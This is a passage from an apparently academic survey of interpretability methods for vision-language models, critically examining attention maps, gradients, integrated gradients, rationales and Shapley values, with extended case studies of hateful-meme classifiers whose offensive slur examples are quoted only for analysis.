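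Cao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the combined weights of all 144 heads to decide whether a phrase and a region belonged together. For UNITER, it was right 52.0% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A second classifier, which only had to name the type of object in a pair known to be linked, was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight types. But the same classifier reached 58.0% on a UNITER with random weights. For LXMERT, the untrained model did better than the trained one (66.0% against 54.5%).

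The 52.0% seems to contradict the result for VisualBERT, where a single head picked out the right region half the time, but the two studies used different models and tasks. Li and colleagues checked which region gets the most attention from a given phrase, so only the ranking within one picture mattered. Cao and colleagues' classifier had to judge each pair separately, which requires weights that mean the same thing in different pictures. Attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so 0.1 may be the highest weight in a crowded scene and a low one in a simple scene. Cao and colleagues suggest instead that the heads behave too differently across types of objects for one classifier to handle them all. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one, a fixed brightness threshold would be an unreliable way to decide whether the model linked a pair.

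### Attention as a measure of which modality dominates

Cao and colleagues also used attention to ask whether UNITER relied more on the text or on the image. UNITER puts a special token, written [CLS], at the start of its input, and classifiers usually take its final vector as their input. For a modality $M$ (the words or the regions) and a head $h$, they defined

$$I_{M,h}=\sum_{i\in M}\alpha^{h}_{\mathrm{CLS},i}$$

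which is the total attention that [CLS] gives to that modality. They left out attention to the special tokens, so the two totals needn't sum to 1.

On average, the text received more attention than the image, especially in the middle layers. Input length doesn't explain this, because there are usually more image regions than words. In an untrained model, [CLS] gave 0.66 of its attention to the image and 0.28 to the text, so training reversed the order. Cao and colleagues concluded that the model relies more on text than on images to make decisions.

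Earlier layers may have moved information from the image into a text position, so attention to that position doesn't by itself show that the model is using the text. Suppose [CLS] gives 0.6 of its attention to text positions and 0.3 to image positions, and half of the information at the text positions came from the image. If the image positions still hold only image information, 0.3 of the attention reaches information from the text and 0.6 reaches information from the image.

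Cao and colleagues' results suggest that such mixing happens. They sorted UNITER's vectors into two clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the division between words and image regions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On Flickr30K, the score fell from 0.36 in the first layer to 0.20 in the last, so the two modalities became harder to tell apart with depth. They also examined the pretrained model, which had no task and so made no decisions.

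They also describe text as dominant in both types of model, although they couldn't apply the [CLS] measure to LXMERT, where the token cannot attend to both modalities at once. Their evidence for LXMERT is the weak attention from phrases to regions. *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (2021) repeats the finding for both models, but it removes inputs for its own measurements instead of reading attention. Other researchers use gradients or Shapley values for the same purpose.

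### Localisation heads in VLMs

For VLMs that generate text, the best evidence of matching comes from *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attention map averaged over layers and heads was sparse and noisy, but a few heads consistently highlighted the object that the text described. Kang and colleagues call these localisation heads.

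They read the attention from the last text token to the visual tokens. This token is often a full stop, but it is the only one in the text that can draw on the whole phrase. They then selected the heads in three steps, using 1,000 image-description pairs from the training set of RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that each describe one object in a photograph.

1. They kept the heads that put enough of their attention on the image. The threshold for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.24.
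2. For each picture, they chose the ten remaining heads with the most compact attention maps.
3. They counted how often they had chosen each head and kept the three most frequent ones.

To measure compactness, Kang and colleagues marked every patch with above-average attention and grouped neighbouring marked patches into clusters $C_1,\dots,C_N$. The spatial entropy is then

$$H=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}P(C_n)\log P(C_n),\qquad P(C_n)=\frac{|C_n|}{\sum_m |C_m|}$$

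where $|C_n|$ is the number of patches in a cluster. A map with one cluster has an entropy of 0, and a map with two clusters of equal size has an entropy of $\log 2$.

None of these steps uses the annotated boxes, so the heads weren't selected for matching the correct object. Even so, heads that were selected more often had maps that overlapped better with the correct object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model tested. To predict a box, Kang and colleagues smoothed and added the maps of three heads, kept the high-attention area, and drew a box around its largest part. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, this box was correct (IoU of at least 0.5) for 87.2% of the descriptions in RefCOCO's validation set. Shikra-13B, a model fine-tuned to give locations, reached 87.8%, and the best earlier method without training reached 65.0%. The approach worked for all ten VLMs they tried, though the two smallest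 reached only 73% to 74%.

The result depends heavily on the choice of heads. Accuracy fell to 23.9% when heads were chosen only for how much they attended to the image, and to 31.3% when they were chosen only for compactness. Choosing the three heads separately for each picture gave 67.4%. This method can fail because the most compact map for a particular picture may be centred on something the text doesn't mention. Anyone who looks through a model's heads for the map that seems clearest runs the same risk. Averaging five heads instead of three lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's score for outlining objects from 76.1 to 65.7.

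A fixed set of heads can also help explain a mistake. When the description was "third from right" in a picture of bananas, LLaVA-1.5-13B's map covered both the third and the fourth banana, so it highlighted the right kind of object without isolating the one described.

### Agreement with human attention

Another way to judge a map is to compare it with where people look. The usual dataset for this is VQA-HAT, from the 2016 paper *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* by Abhishek Das and colleagues. It contains heat maps that people made for questions about images.

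In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) made this comparison for a recent VLM, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. GLIMPSE is a form of gradient-weighted attention that combines the maps for all the words of an answer and gives later layers more weight. For each question, Shen averaged heat maps from at least three people and compared the result with the maps from several methods, using two measures. Rank correlation compares the two maps over the whole image. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) measures how many standard deviations the method's map is above its own average at the 5% of locations that people attended to most.

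| Method | Rank correlation | NSS |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, averaged | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| Attention rollout | −0.010 | −0.082 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method, all layers | −0.153 | −0.205 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.591 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 1.014 |

The averaged attention weights had almost no correlation with human attention over the whole image, though they were somewhat higher where people attended most. This isn't surprising given what Kang and colleagues found about averaging. A few selected heads might have matched human attention much better, but Shen didn't test that.

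All five rows describe the same model, yet the correlation ranges from −0.153 to 0.250. The correlation therefore depends on the method as well as the model, and a low value doesn't show that the model attends to the wrong regions. An earlier study used a different method on VQA-HAT, found a correlation of −0.20, and concluded that VLMs attend to different regions than people do. Shen disputes this, but acknowledges that the two studies used different models and perhaps different subsets of the data. Shen also reports the GLIMPSE settings that gave the best results, and without the extra weight on later layers, the correlation was −0.167. Adjusting a method until its maps resemble human ones makes the resemblance weaker evidence about the model.

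Even a perfect correlation would only establish plausibility, because the human maps contain no information about how the model reached its answer. In one example, the model was asked what type of tennis court a picture showed and correctly answered clay. People looked at the player, whereas GLIMPSE highlighted the clay surface and the lines. If GLIMPSE correctly showed what the model relied on, a map centred on the player would have agreed better with people but been less faithful to the model. Shen also says that agreement with human attention doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

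Still, the two are related. When Shen removed image patches in order of importance, the model's confidence fell slightly faster when the human maps set the order than when GLIMPSE's did. This suggests that the model depended mostly on the regions people consider relevant to these questions. We infer this from removing the patches and couldn't have inferred it from the agreement between the maps.

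### From a match to an output

These studies give good evidence that some heads match words or phrases to the right regions, but much less evidence that the output depended on the match. Li and colleagues examined VisualBERT's heads before fine-tuning it, so there was no task output for the match to explain. But Hee and colleagues' maps of slurs come from models trained to classify memes.

*One does not fit all!* (2022) tested whether attention heads match phrases to image regions in models that received the same image from more than one vision encoder. A head counted as correct if the visual token that received the most attention from a phrase overlapped the annotated box at all. The less accurate encoder in a pair still scored above 10%, which the paper takes as a sign that the model learns to "utilize" both. But if a box covers a tenth of an image divided into a grid, a randomly chosen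 patch will overlap it at least 10% of the time. A model could also match phrases to an encoder's tokens without using the match in its answer.

Kang and colleagues report in their appendix that on RefCOCOg, a version of the dataset with longer descriptions, the localisation heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the correct box 82.3% of the time, but the model's own output was correct only 2.9% of the time. They suggest that the heads may give only indirect support when the model generates text as usual. However, LLaVA may simply be bad at writing coordinates, and the same heads might still matter when it answers a question about the object.

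To find out whether a model needs particular attention heads, researchers have to switch them off. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* that Kang and colleagues never tested whether the models needed the localisation heads. When Park and colleagues ran that test, they found that grounding accuracy depended far more on a different set of heads, which attend to the right region while the model is writing its answer.

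## Attention maps of hateful-meme classifiers and what they showed about slurs

When a meme calls a woman a "dishwasher", nothing in the word's ordinary meaning links it to her, so a classifier that links the two may have learned the insult. Hee and colleagues looked for such links in the attention maps of models trained on hateful memes and concluded that the models had learned them. Their evidence is a few selected maps, and they did not report most of the comparisons that could have ruled out other explanations.

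### Two slurs in VisualBERT

Hee and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the Hateful Memes dataset: ViLBERT and VisualBERT, each with and without earlier training on captioned images. They had no labels for the official test set, so they used 500 memes from a development set, 246 of them hateful. The maps they published all come from VisualBERT.

The model received 100 boxes per picture, so to avoid cluttering the maps, they drew only the nine that contributed most to its decision. They searched for memes containing "dishwasher", "goat" or "goat-f\*cker", a slur that accuses Muslim men of bestiality. They then showed the four attention heads in which the link between text and image was clearest for the slurs.

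In the first example, the text calls a woman a dishwasher. VisualBERT splits rare words into pieces, here including "##wash" and "##er". In the lower layers, "##er" was linked to seven boxes that contain the woman. In layer 12, the last layer, the link was weaker and involved "##wash" instead. Hee and colleagues interpreted this as a "strong presence" of alignment between the slur and the woman.

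The second meme shows Muslim men with the text "we can f\*ck goats", which contains the parts of the slur but not the whole slur. In the early layers, both "f\*ck" and "goat" had significant attention weights on the boxes with the men. Some of this attention remained in layers 11 and 12, more for "f\*ck" than for "goat".

The early layers looked cleaner because boxes unrelated to a keyword attended to the separator token instead. Hee and colleagues cite the "no-op" explanation of attention sinks and treat these weights as having little effect on the output. That is plausible, but it may not hold for the early layers of a model that also processes images. Clark and colleagues' evidence for the explanation came from a text-only BERT, and the effect they measured with gradients was small only from layer 5 on.

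The direction of the attention is also unclear. In the remark about separators, boxes attend to words, while in the goat example, words attend to boxes. These are different weights in VisualBERT, and one can be high while the other is low. In Cao and colleagues' tests of UNITER, attention from regions to phrases was a better sign of a match than attention from phrases to regions.

### Two false positives

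Hee and colleagues also examined harmless memes that VisualBERT had classified as hateful. One has the text "I ordered a dishwasher and they sent me a sandwich maker". The tokens for "dishwasher" and "sandwich" contributed strongly to the hateful classification and also attended significantly to an image region containing a woman. The researchers inferred that the model had probably learned to flag memes that combine such keywords with pictures of women. If so, it had learned to link the slur to women but applied the link too widely.

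But the model may have been right. Many people would read that sentence as the familiar sexist joke when it appears with a picture of a woman. If the label is wrong, the example doesn't show excessive sensitivity.

The other text is "goat meat is very popular in Islamic countries". Attention from "Islamic" to every box was low, so Hee and colleagues suggested that the bias against this word arises in the text alone.

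To find out which words had contributed to the verdicts, they used integrated gradients rather than attention. Hee, Kumaresan and colleagues (2023), in *MATK*, a toolkit for analysing meme classifiers, describe this method as averaging the gradient of the output along a straight line through the space of inputs. The line runs from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a text of empty tokens, to the actual input $x$. If $F$ is the score for "hateful", component $i$ of the input gets

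$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its vector's components. All the attributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, the difference between the score for the meme and the score for the baseline.

Averaging gradients along the line helps where an ordinary gradient fails. In the earlier picture of two skunks, either skunk is enough for the verdict. Let the score be $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$, where each $x_i$ is 0 if that skunk is absent and 1 if it is present. With both present, the score is at its maximum and both gradients are 0, as if neither skunk mattered. Along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, each gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Integrated gradients therefore give each skunk 0.5, and the two attributions add up to the score of 1.

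The method's result depends on the baseline, which Hee and colleagues don't specify, and the points along the line are blends of word vectors that never occur in a real text. Even so, it gives better evidence that "Islamic" raised the score than an attention map does, because it measures how the score responds to the word.

The claim that the bias lies in the text alone has less support, since it rests on one word not attending to the boxes. Information from the picture could have reached the classifier through another word or through the [CLS] token. Replacing the picture would test the claim directly. If the model still flagged the sentence over a picture of a bowl of fruit, the text would be enough to trigger the flag.

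Later work makes it more plausible that hateful-meme classifiers in general are biased against group names. *FBHM* (2026), a benchmark for hateful-meme detection with vision-language models, examined a sample of 50 harmless memes that had been flagged as hateful. One cluster of 19 contained texts that name a group, such as "average gay addictions".

A training set with more hateful memes than harmless ones could also produce false positives, even if the model had no bias about particular words. Hee and colleagues report that 5,493 of the 8,500 training memes were hateful. But for a later version of the dataset, Hee and Lee (2025) report 3,007 hateful memes and 5,493 harmless ones in *Demystifying Hateful Content*. One of the tables probably has its columns swapped. If the later table is right, the imbalance would have pushed the model towards "harmless" and couldn't explain the false positives.

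### What four selected heads can show

If the seven boxes that show the woman are among the nine in the dishwasher map, a box picked at random from the nine has a $7/9$, or 78%, chance of showing her. On that assumption, a bright box on the woman is weak evidence of a link. The boxes were also selected for their contribution to the decision, which probably favours the most prominent person in the picture.

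But the map shows more than one bright box. If "##er" was linked to exactly the seven boxes with the woman, and the other two were linked to the separator, the head separated the relevant boxes from the irrelevant ones. If a head linked "##er" to seven of the nine boxes at random, the chance of getting exactly those seven would be 1 in 36, or about 3%.

That would be fairly good evidence if Hee and colleagues had chosen the head in advance. But they could choose from all 144 of VisualBERT's heads. For a second illustrative calculation, suppose that each head has a 3% chance of showing a given pattern, independently of the others. The probability that at least one head shows it is

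$$1-0.97^{144}\approx 0.988$$

or 98.8%. On average, 4.3 heads would show it, and the paper displays four.

Nobody has measured the 3%, and the heads of a trained model are unlikely to be independent, so the true probability could be much lower. But the link involved "##er" in the lower layers and "##wash" in layer 12, and a link with any piece of the word would presumably have counted, which raises the probability. The calculation shows only that maps selected in this way would look convincing even if the links had arisen by chance.

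The link in layer 12 has another problem besides selection. If the classifier used only the final [CLS] vector, as is usual, the link came too late to affect the prediction.

### The missing comparisons

The most informative comparison would be with the same word in a harmless meme. Wu and Mebane (2021), in *MARMOT*, had already published such a comparison for a different classifier. Their model passes the meme's text, automatically generated captions and image features through a BERT encoder together, so its attention maps can link words in the meme to words in the caption. They showed maps from the same head (the twelfth in layer 10) for a hateful meme and a harmless one with the same text but different pictures.

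The token "dish" attended strongly to the word "woman" in the hateful meme's caption and to "man" in the harmless one's. The head apparently linked "dish" to whatever person was in the picture, whether or not the meme was insulting. The model did distinguish the two memes, giving the first a 0.987 probability of being hateful and the second 0.225. Since their text was the same, the image must have made the difference. But the strong link between "dish" and a person appeared in both memes, so it couldn't be used to predict which one the model would flag.

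The contrast is clearer in another of their examples, a hateful meme that combines the word "russian" with an animal that the captioning model took for a cow. "Russian" gave a lot of attention to "cow", but it gave almost none to the caption when a different picture made the meme harmless. Wu and Mebane think such differences show the model learning important associations between image and text, but they say the maps don't show what caused a classification.

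Hee and colleagues could have made a similar comparison with the dataset's benign confounders. If "##er" attended just as strongly to a man beside a broken dishwasher, the link would have little to do with a sexist slur.

Other words in the same meme would be another useful control. If "ordered" or "and" also attended to the woman, the head may just attend to the most prominent person. This is plausible in VisualBERT, where even punctuation marks can attend to a fitting region.

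The published maps also can't show whether training on memes produced the links, because VisualBERT already linked words to the people they describe before any fine-tuning. To attribute a link to the hateful-meme training, researchers would have to compare the same heads before and after it. A summary of all 144 heads over many memes would show whether the four selected heads were typical.

None of these comparisons would establish that the verdict depended on the link. Testing that would require masking the boxes that show the woman and checking whether the model still classified the meme as hateful. Masking the same number of other boxes would show whether any loss of image content has the same effect. If the model still classified the meme as hateful with every box showing the woman masked, the attention from "##er" to those boxes couldn't be necessary for the verdict.

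Hee and colleagues make a modest claim in the abstract, that the models can ground slurs "to a certain extent". A few examples are enough to show that this can happen, and a five-page paper can't be expected to settle how a classifier works. The false positives also fit their account. A model that had learned to link "dishwasher" with women and to treat the combination as hateful would flag a harmless meme that contained both.

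The modest claim is reasonable if it means only that some heads put attention on the right person. But the paper's conclusion omits that qualification and says that the models "can perform visual-text slurs grounding". The false positives also fit a simpler explanation, that the word "dishwasher" is enough for the model to classify a meme as hateful, whatever the picture shows. Wu and Mebane observed that most memes with "dishwasher" or "sandwich maker" in the training and validation data are hateful, so a model could learn this from the text alone. Their own model evidently used the picture too, but that doesn't show whether VisualBERT did.

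### Attention maps as a way to mark hateful content

*A Context-Aware Contrastive Learning Framework for Hateful Meme Detection and Segmentation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents HateSieve, a system meant to mark the parts of a meme that make it hateful, with attention maps as part of its output. HateSieve adds several attention layers to CLIP, a pair of encoders for images and texts, and trains them to give a hateful meme a representation more similar to that of another hateful meme than to that of a harmless one. It then averages the attention weights over these layers to make a map in which the brightness of each image patch is its average attention to the meme's words.

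By this definition, a bright patch draws heavily on the text, though a reader would more naturally take brightness to show how much the classifier's decision drew on the patch. In the workflow Su and colleagues describe, the system also extracts the maps before the classifier is trained on labelled memes. If that order is accurate, the maps can't reflect anything the classifier learned from the labels.

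Su and colleagues had people and VLMs judge whether the maps for 100 memes highlighted the targeted group or the hateful elements, and whether the highlighted image parts were related to the highlighted words. HateSieve did better than the models it was compared with. Both questions are about plausibility, so the judges could have answered yes even if the classifier had ignored everything the map highlighted.

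A manual check of about 300 memes gives some idea of how loosely the maps and the verdicts are connected:

| Type of meme | Number | Target marked correctly | Meme classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist | 147 | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| Religion | 78 | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Sexist | 45 | 100% | 86.7% |
| Disability | 21 | 100% | 71.4% |
| Homophobic | 12 | 100% | 50.0% |

In the last three groups, the system marked the target correctly in all 78 memes but classified 18 of them wrongly. A moderator who saw a correct map would still have had to check the classification. These figures give no evidence that the maps are faithful, but they don't prove that the maps are unfaithful either, because a model can use the right part of a meme and still misclassify it.

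### Written rationales

Some researchers who had used attention maps later moved away from them. The MATK toolkit, from the same group as the slur study, offers integrated gradients and LIME but not attention maps. LIME hides different parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results to estimate how much each part contributed.

Hee and Lee, two of the three researchers behind the slur study, wrote in 2025 that attention mechanisms make it hard to identify which features influence a decision. Their alternative, IntMeme, uses text that people can read. A VLM first writes three sentences about the meme's message and any prejudice in it, without being told the correct label. One encoder processes this interpretation, another processes the meme, and a final layer uses both outputs to classify the meme.

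The interpretation is an input to the classifier, so it can influence the classification, unlike an explanation written afterwards. To test whether it helps, Hee and Lee trained versions of the system with only the meme or only the interpretation. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random hateful meme a higher score than a random harmless one. With interpretations from the VLM mPLUG-Owl, the AUROC on Facebook's memes was 77.3% for the interpretation alone, 78.5% for the meme alone and 81.5% for both.

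The interpretations therefore contain information that is useful on average, but the classifier also receives the meme directly, so it can classify a particular meme without using the interpretation. Three students rated the interpretations of 150 hateful memes, giving average scores of 3.21 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.15 for helpfulness. They rated the quality of the texts and could not tell whether the classifier had used them.

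Hee and Lee came closer to testing faithfulness when they applied LIME to two memes. One shows a crowd with rainbow flags, with text asking when the reader last saw "so many mentally ill people on a street". The VLM missed the attack on LGBTQ people and wrote that the meme was about mental illness in the community. IntMeme still classified the meme correctly, and according to LIME, the words "mentally", "mental" and "ill" contributed substantially. If LIME's attributions are accurate, the model classified the meme correctly partly because of a mistaken interpretation. Hee and Lee treat the LIME results as support for written interpretations. The results do suggest that the classifier used the text, but a moderator who relied on this text would have misunderstood the meme.

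More recent systems often use a single VLM that writes an explanation and then gives its verdict, an approach that *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls "explain-then-detect". The verdict can depend on the explanation because a VLM's later words can draw on its earlier ones. But it may not, since the model can also draw on the meme directly.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, found that training a model to explain a meme before labeling it can reduce accuracy. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Facebook's memes, it was right 72.0% of the time if trained to explain first and 75.6% if trained to give only the label. They attribute the difference to interference between explaining and labeling. Their method, ProKDA, separates the two tasks. The model first learns from explanations that other models wrote after being shown the correct label, and then learns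 to give a label without an explanation. This model was right 83.5% of the time.

Separating the tasks makes faithfulness harder to assume, because if the model gives its verdict first, an explanation it later writes on request can't have helped it reach that verdict. Xu and colleagues had two GPT models and three students rate the explanations for informativeness, readability, soundness and persuasiveness. The students' average persuasiveness score rose from 2.39 out of 5 for the original model to 4.06 for ProKDA, which means they found the explanations more plausible, but the ratings don't test faithfulness.

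*Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) provides 1,557 short human-written rationales, such as "insult black people", and scores a model's rationale by its similarity to the human one. A model that flagged a meme because of a single word could still get a high score by naming the right group.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, tested whether rationales are true by splitting each one into small factual claims about the picture, such as what objects it contains and how they relate, and checking each claim against the image. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on a set of memes about COVID-19, with several methods for producing a rationale and a verdict.

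| Method | Correct verdicts | Visual claims supported by the image |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale, then verdict | 60.5% | 69.1% |
| ALARM | 66.4% | 73.3% |
| MIND | 68.6% | 55.6% |
| U-CoT+ | 72.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepEyes | 75.4% | 66.0% |

The four more elaborate methods all gave more correct verdicts than the simple one, but three of them made a larger share of false claims about the picture. DeepEyes can crop and enlarge parts of the image before it answers, but its rationales were still slightly less accurate than the simple method's. Rationales with no false visual claims could be wrong in other ways, such as correctly calling a meme harmful but naming the wrong target.

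Wang and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with rewards for claims that the image supports. On the same memes, 94.5% of its claims were supported, compared with 71.2% after similar training without those rewards, and its verdicts were correct 78.0% of the time instead of 74.0%. This is an improvement for moderators who need an accurate description of the meme.

They call what they measure "rationale faithfulness", but it differs from faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. A rationale can describe the woman and the joke correctly and still be unfaithful if the model flagged the meme only because of the word "dishwasher". Conversely, if a model flagged a meme because it misidentified an umbrella as a rifle, a rationale citing the rifle would be faithful but factually wrong.

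The ratings, similarity scores and fact checks evaluate the finished text. Testing whether a verdict depends on its rationale would require editing the rationale, for example from "the text insults the woman" to "the text advertises a kitchen appliance", and letting the model continue from there. With IntMeme, one could keep the meme and replace its interpretation with another meme's. If the verdicts stayed the same, the explanations would be no more faithful than an attention map that highlights boxes the verdict doesn't depend on.

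## Whether the image or the text drives hateful-meme predictions

Besides producing the maps for the single words "dishwasher" and "goat", Hee and colleagues compared how much the whole image and the text contribute to a classifier's predictions, and concluded that the image contributes more. They based this conclusion on gradients, not attention weights, so the objections to attention maps don't apply to it. But it has different problems, and by several other measurements the text contributes more.

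### The gradient table

Hee and colleagues used backpropagation to compute a gradient for every word and every image region. They normalised the gradients and added them up separately for the text and the image, leaving out the empty tokens that pad short texts. The table gives the averages over their 500 memes, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 4.096 (0.774) | 3.183 (0.900) |
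| ViLBERT, first trained on captioned images | 4.145 (0.730) | 3.130 (0.882) |
| VisualBERT | 7.705 (2.180) | 3.006 (0.804) |
| VisualBERT, first trained on captioned images | 6.444 (0.976) | 3.112 (0.843) |

The image has a higher value than the text in all four models. The difference is about 30% in the two versions of ViLBERT, and the image's value is more than twice the text's in the two versions of VisualBERT.

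A gradient measures sensitivity, meaning how fast the output would change if an input changed very slightly. An input's contribution also depends on how far the input is from a neutral value. Take a toy classifier with the score

$$F=0.5\,t+2\,v$$

where $t$ stands for how insulting the text is and $v$ for how unflattering the picture is. A meme with $t=1$ and $v=0.1$ gets a score of $0.5+0.2=0.7$, most of which comes from the text. But the gradient is 0.5 for the text and 2 for the image, so going by gradients, the image would seem four times as important.

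Integrated gradients, which Hee and colleagues used to find the words behind two false positives, would have avoided this problem. With a baseline of zero, they attribute 0.5 to the text and 0.2 to the image, and such values can be added up by modality.

### Fourteen words and a hundred regions

Hee and colleagues suggest that the image may have higher values because the models favour the modality with more features. Memes in the validation data have 14 words on average, whereas the models always receive 100 image regions. If so, the higher values would reflect a real preference in the models, but the unequal numbers may also have distorted the measurement.

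The paper says that the researchers normalised the gradients "by their magnitude" to make the two modalities comparable. One reading is that they reduced each word or region to a single number, scaled each modality's list of numbers to length 1, and added up the absolute values. A modality with gradients $g_1,\dots,g_n$ would then get

$$S=\frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}\le\sqrt{n}$$

The value reaches $\sqrt{n}$ when all the gradients are the same size and falls to 1 when only one of them differs from zero. The paper doesn't contain this calculation, and the calculation holds only if the normalisation worked this way. If it did, 14 words could reach at most $\sqrt{14}\approx 3.7$ and 100 regions could reach 10, whatever the image's influence. The four text averages, between 3.0 and 3.2, are already close to their ceiling. VisualBERT's image average of 7.7 is higher than even the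 longest meme's text could have scored, since that meme has 54 words and $\sqrt{54}\approx 7.3$. (Splitting rare words into pieces would raise the text ceilings somewhat.)

Scaling to length 1 also removes the size of the gradients, which the comparison was supposed to measure. If a text has two words with gradients of 3 and 4, the gradient vector has length 5, so the text gets $0.6+0.8=1.4$. If an image has four regions with gradients of only 0.001 each, every region becomes 0.5 and the image gets 2. The image gets the higher value although the output hardly responds to it. On this reading, the table shows how evenly each model's sensitivity is spread over its inputs, and VisualBERT's is spread over more regions than ViLBERT's.

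Hee and colleagues probably scaled the gradients of each modality separately, so the table is weak evidence that the image contributes more. Scaling them together would have preserved their relative size, but it doesn't fit the table well. With 14 text inputs and 100 image inputs, the text's sum $a$ and the image's sum $b$ would have to satisfy $a^2/14+b^2/100\le 1$, and VisualBERT's averages give 1.24.

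### Classifiers that get only the text or only the image

The baseline scores published with the Hateful Memes dataset allow a simpler comparison. Kiela and colleagues trained some classifiers on the text alone, some on the image alone, and others on both. The table gives their AUROC and accuracy on the test set. Random guessing would score 50% on each.

| Classifier | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
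| Image regions only | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| Text only (BERT) | 69.0% | 62.8% |
| BERT and image features, joined at the end | 67.8% | 61.5% |
| ViLBERT | 73.3% | 65.3% |
| VisualBERT | 74.4% | 66.7% |
| VisualBERT, first trained on captioned images | 75.4% | 69.5% |

A classifier can learn much more from the text alone than from the image alone, partly because of how the dataset was built. One in ten test memes is hateful because of its text or image alone, and Kiela and colleagues found that it was almost always the text.

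VisualBERT's AUROC is 5.4 points higher than text-only BERT's. Since VisualBERT builds on BERT, the image probably accounts for most of the difference. But adding the text to an image-only classifier raises AUROC by 16.7 points. These scores measure how useful each modality is to a classifier trained on it, which may differ from how a classifier trained on both combines them. For example, VisualBERT could rely on the image even for memes that could be classified from the text alone.

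A classifier that combined the text and the image only at the end had a slightly lower AUROC than one that used the text alone. This type of classifier seems to gain almost nothing from the image, at least on these memes.

### Removing the image or the text from pretrained models

Hee and colleagues write that models draw more on visual than on textual information, and they cite *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* as consistent with this. That paper introduced a test called cross-modal input ablation, which removes one modality and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting hidden parts of the other. It applied the test to five pretrained models, including ViLBERT and VisualBERT, using captioned photographs from Flickr30K Entities.

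One test measured the image's influence on the text. The model predicted the words of a hidden caption phrase, first with the image and then with the features of the image regions replaced by an average feature vector, which carries no information about the picture. A second test measured the text's influence on the image. The model predicted what kind of object a hidden image region showed, with and without the caption. Removing the whole image made the word predictions up to 25% worse, while removing the whole caption made the object predictions only 1% to 10% worse.

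This result doesn't support the claim about memes. It compares the image's effect on one output (a missing word) with the text's effect on another (an object label). Showing that the image contributes more than the text requires removing each separately and measuring the effect on the same output. The missing-word test never removed the rest of the caption, so it can't show whether the model relied more on the image or on the surrounding words. The models also hadn't been trained to classify memes or anything else.

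The gradient table also reverses the order of the models that Hee and colleagues found. VisualBERT has by far the higher image values in the table, but in their study, removing the image affected VisualBERT's word predictions least and ViLBERT's most. Both results could be correct because the tasks differ, but they don't corroborate each other.

The weak effect of the caption may have come from the training labels. The models learned to predict object labels from an automatic detector, whose first choice matched the human label only 38% of the time on a subset of the data. A caption that mentions a girl helps little if the training label is often something else. Testing the models against human labels didn't change the result, but they had still been trained on the noisy ones.

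### Shapley values

Shapley values measure how much the image and the text each contribute to the same output. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide winnings among cooperating players. In a classifier, the inputs are the players and the output is the winnings.

Take the skunk meme with two players, its text and its image. Suppose a classifier gives the following probabilities that the meme is mean:

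| Visible input | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Text only | 0.3 |
| Image only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The text raises the probability by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.7 if it comes after the image. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.45. The image adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between the probability with both inputs and with neither.

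With $n$ players, the Shapley value of player $j$ is its average effect over all possible orders:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(\mathrm{val}(S\cup\{j\})-\mathrm{val}(S)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all players, $S$ is the set of players already visible, and $\mathrm{val}(S)$ is the model's output when only those players are visible. A player that never changes the output gets a value of zero, and two players with the same effect get the same value.

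In the example, the text alone accounts for 0.2 and the image alone for 0.1. The remaining 0.5 appears only when both are visible, and the Shapley values split it evenly. This divides the credit fairly but hides that most of the effect comes from combining text and image, which the Hateful Memes dataset was designed to test.

The same formula can be applied to the baseline scores of Kiela and colleagues, but only as an illustration, because the scores come from separately trained classifiers. Using an AUROC of 50% for no input and VisualBERT's score for both inputs together, the text's share is 17.8 of the 24.4 points above guessing, or 73%, and the image's share is 6.6 points.

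### MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, used Shapley values to measure how much a model relies on each modality. Every word and every image patch is a separate player. To hide a word, they replace it with a mask token, and to hide a patch, they set its pixels to zero. They then add up the absolute Shapley values of the words ($\Phi_T$) and of the patches ($\Phi_I$) and compute the text's share:

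$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I}$$

They use absolute values because a word that lowers the score matters as much as one that raises it. They also divide the image into about as many patches as the text has words, usually 16, so that neither modality gets a larger share just because it has more parts. The comparison of 14 words with 100 regions did not adjust for this difference in number.

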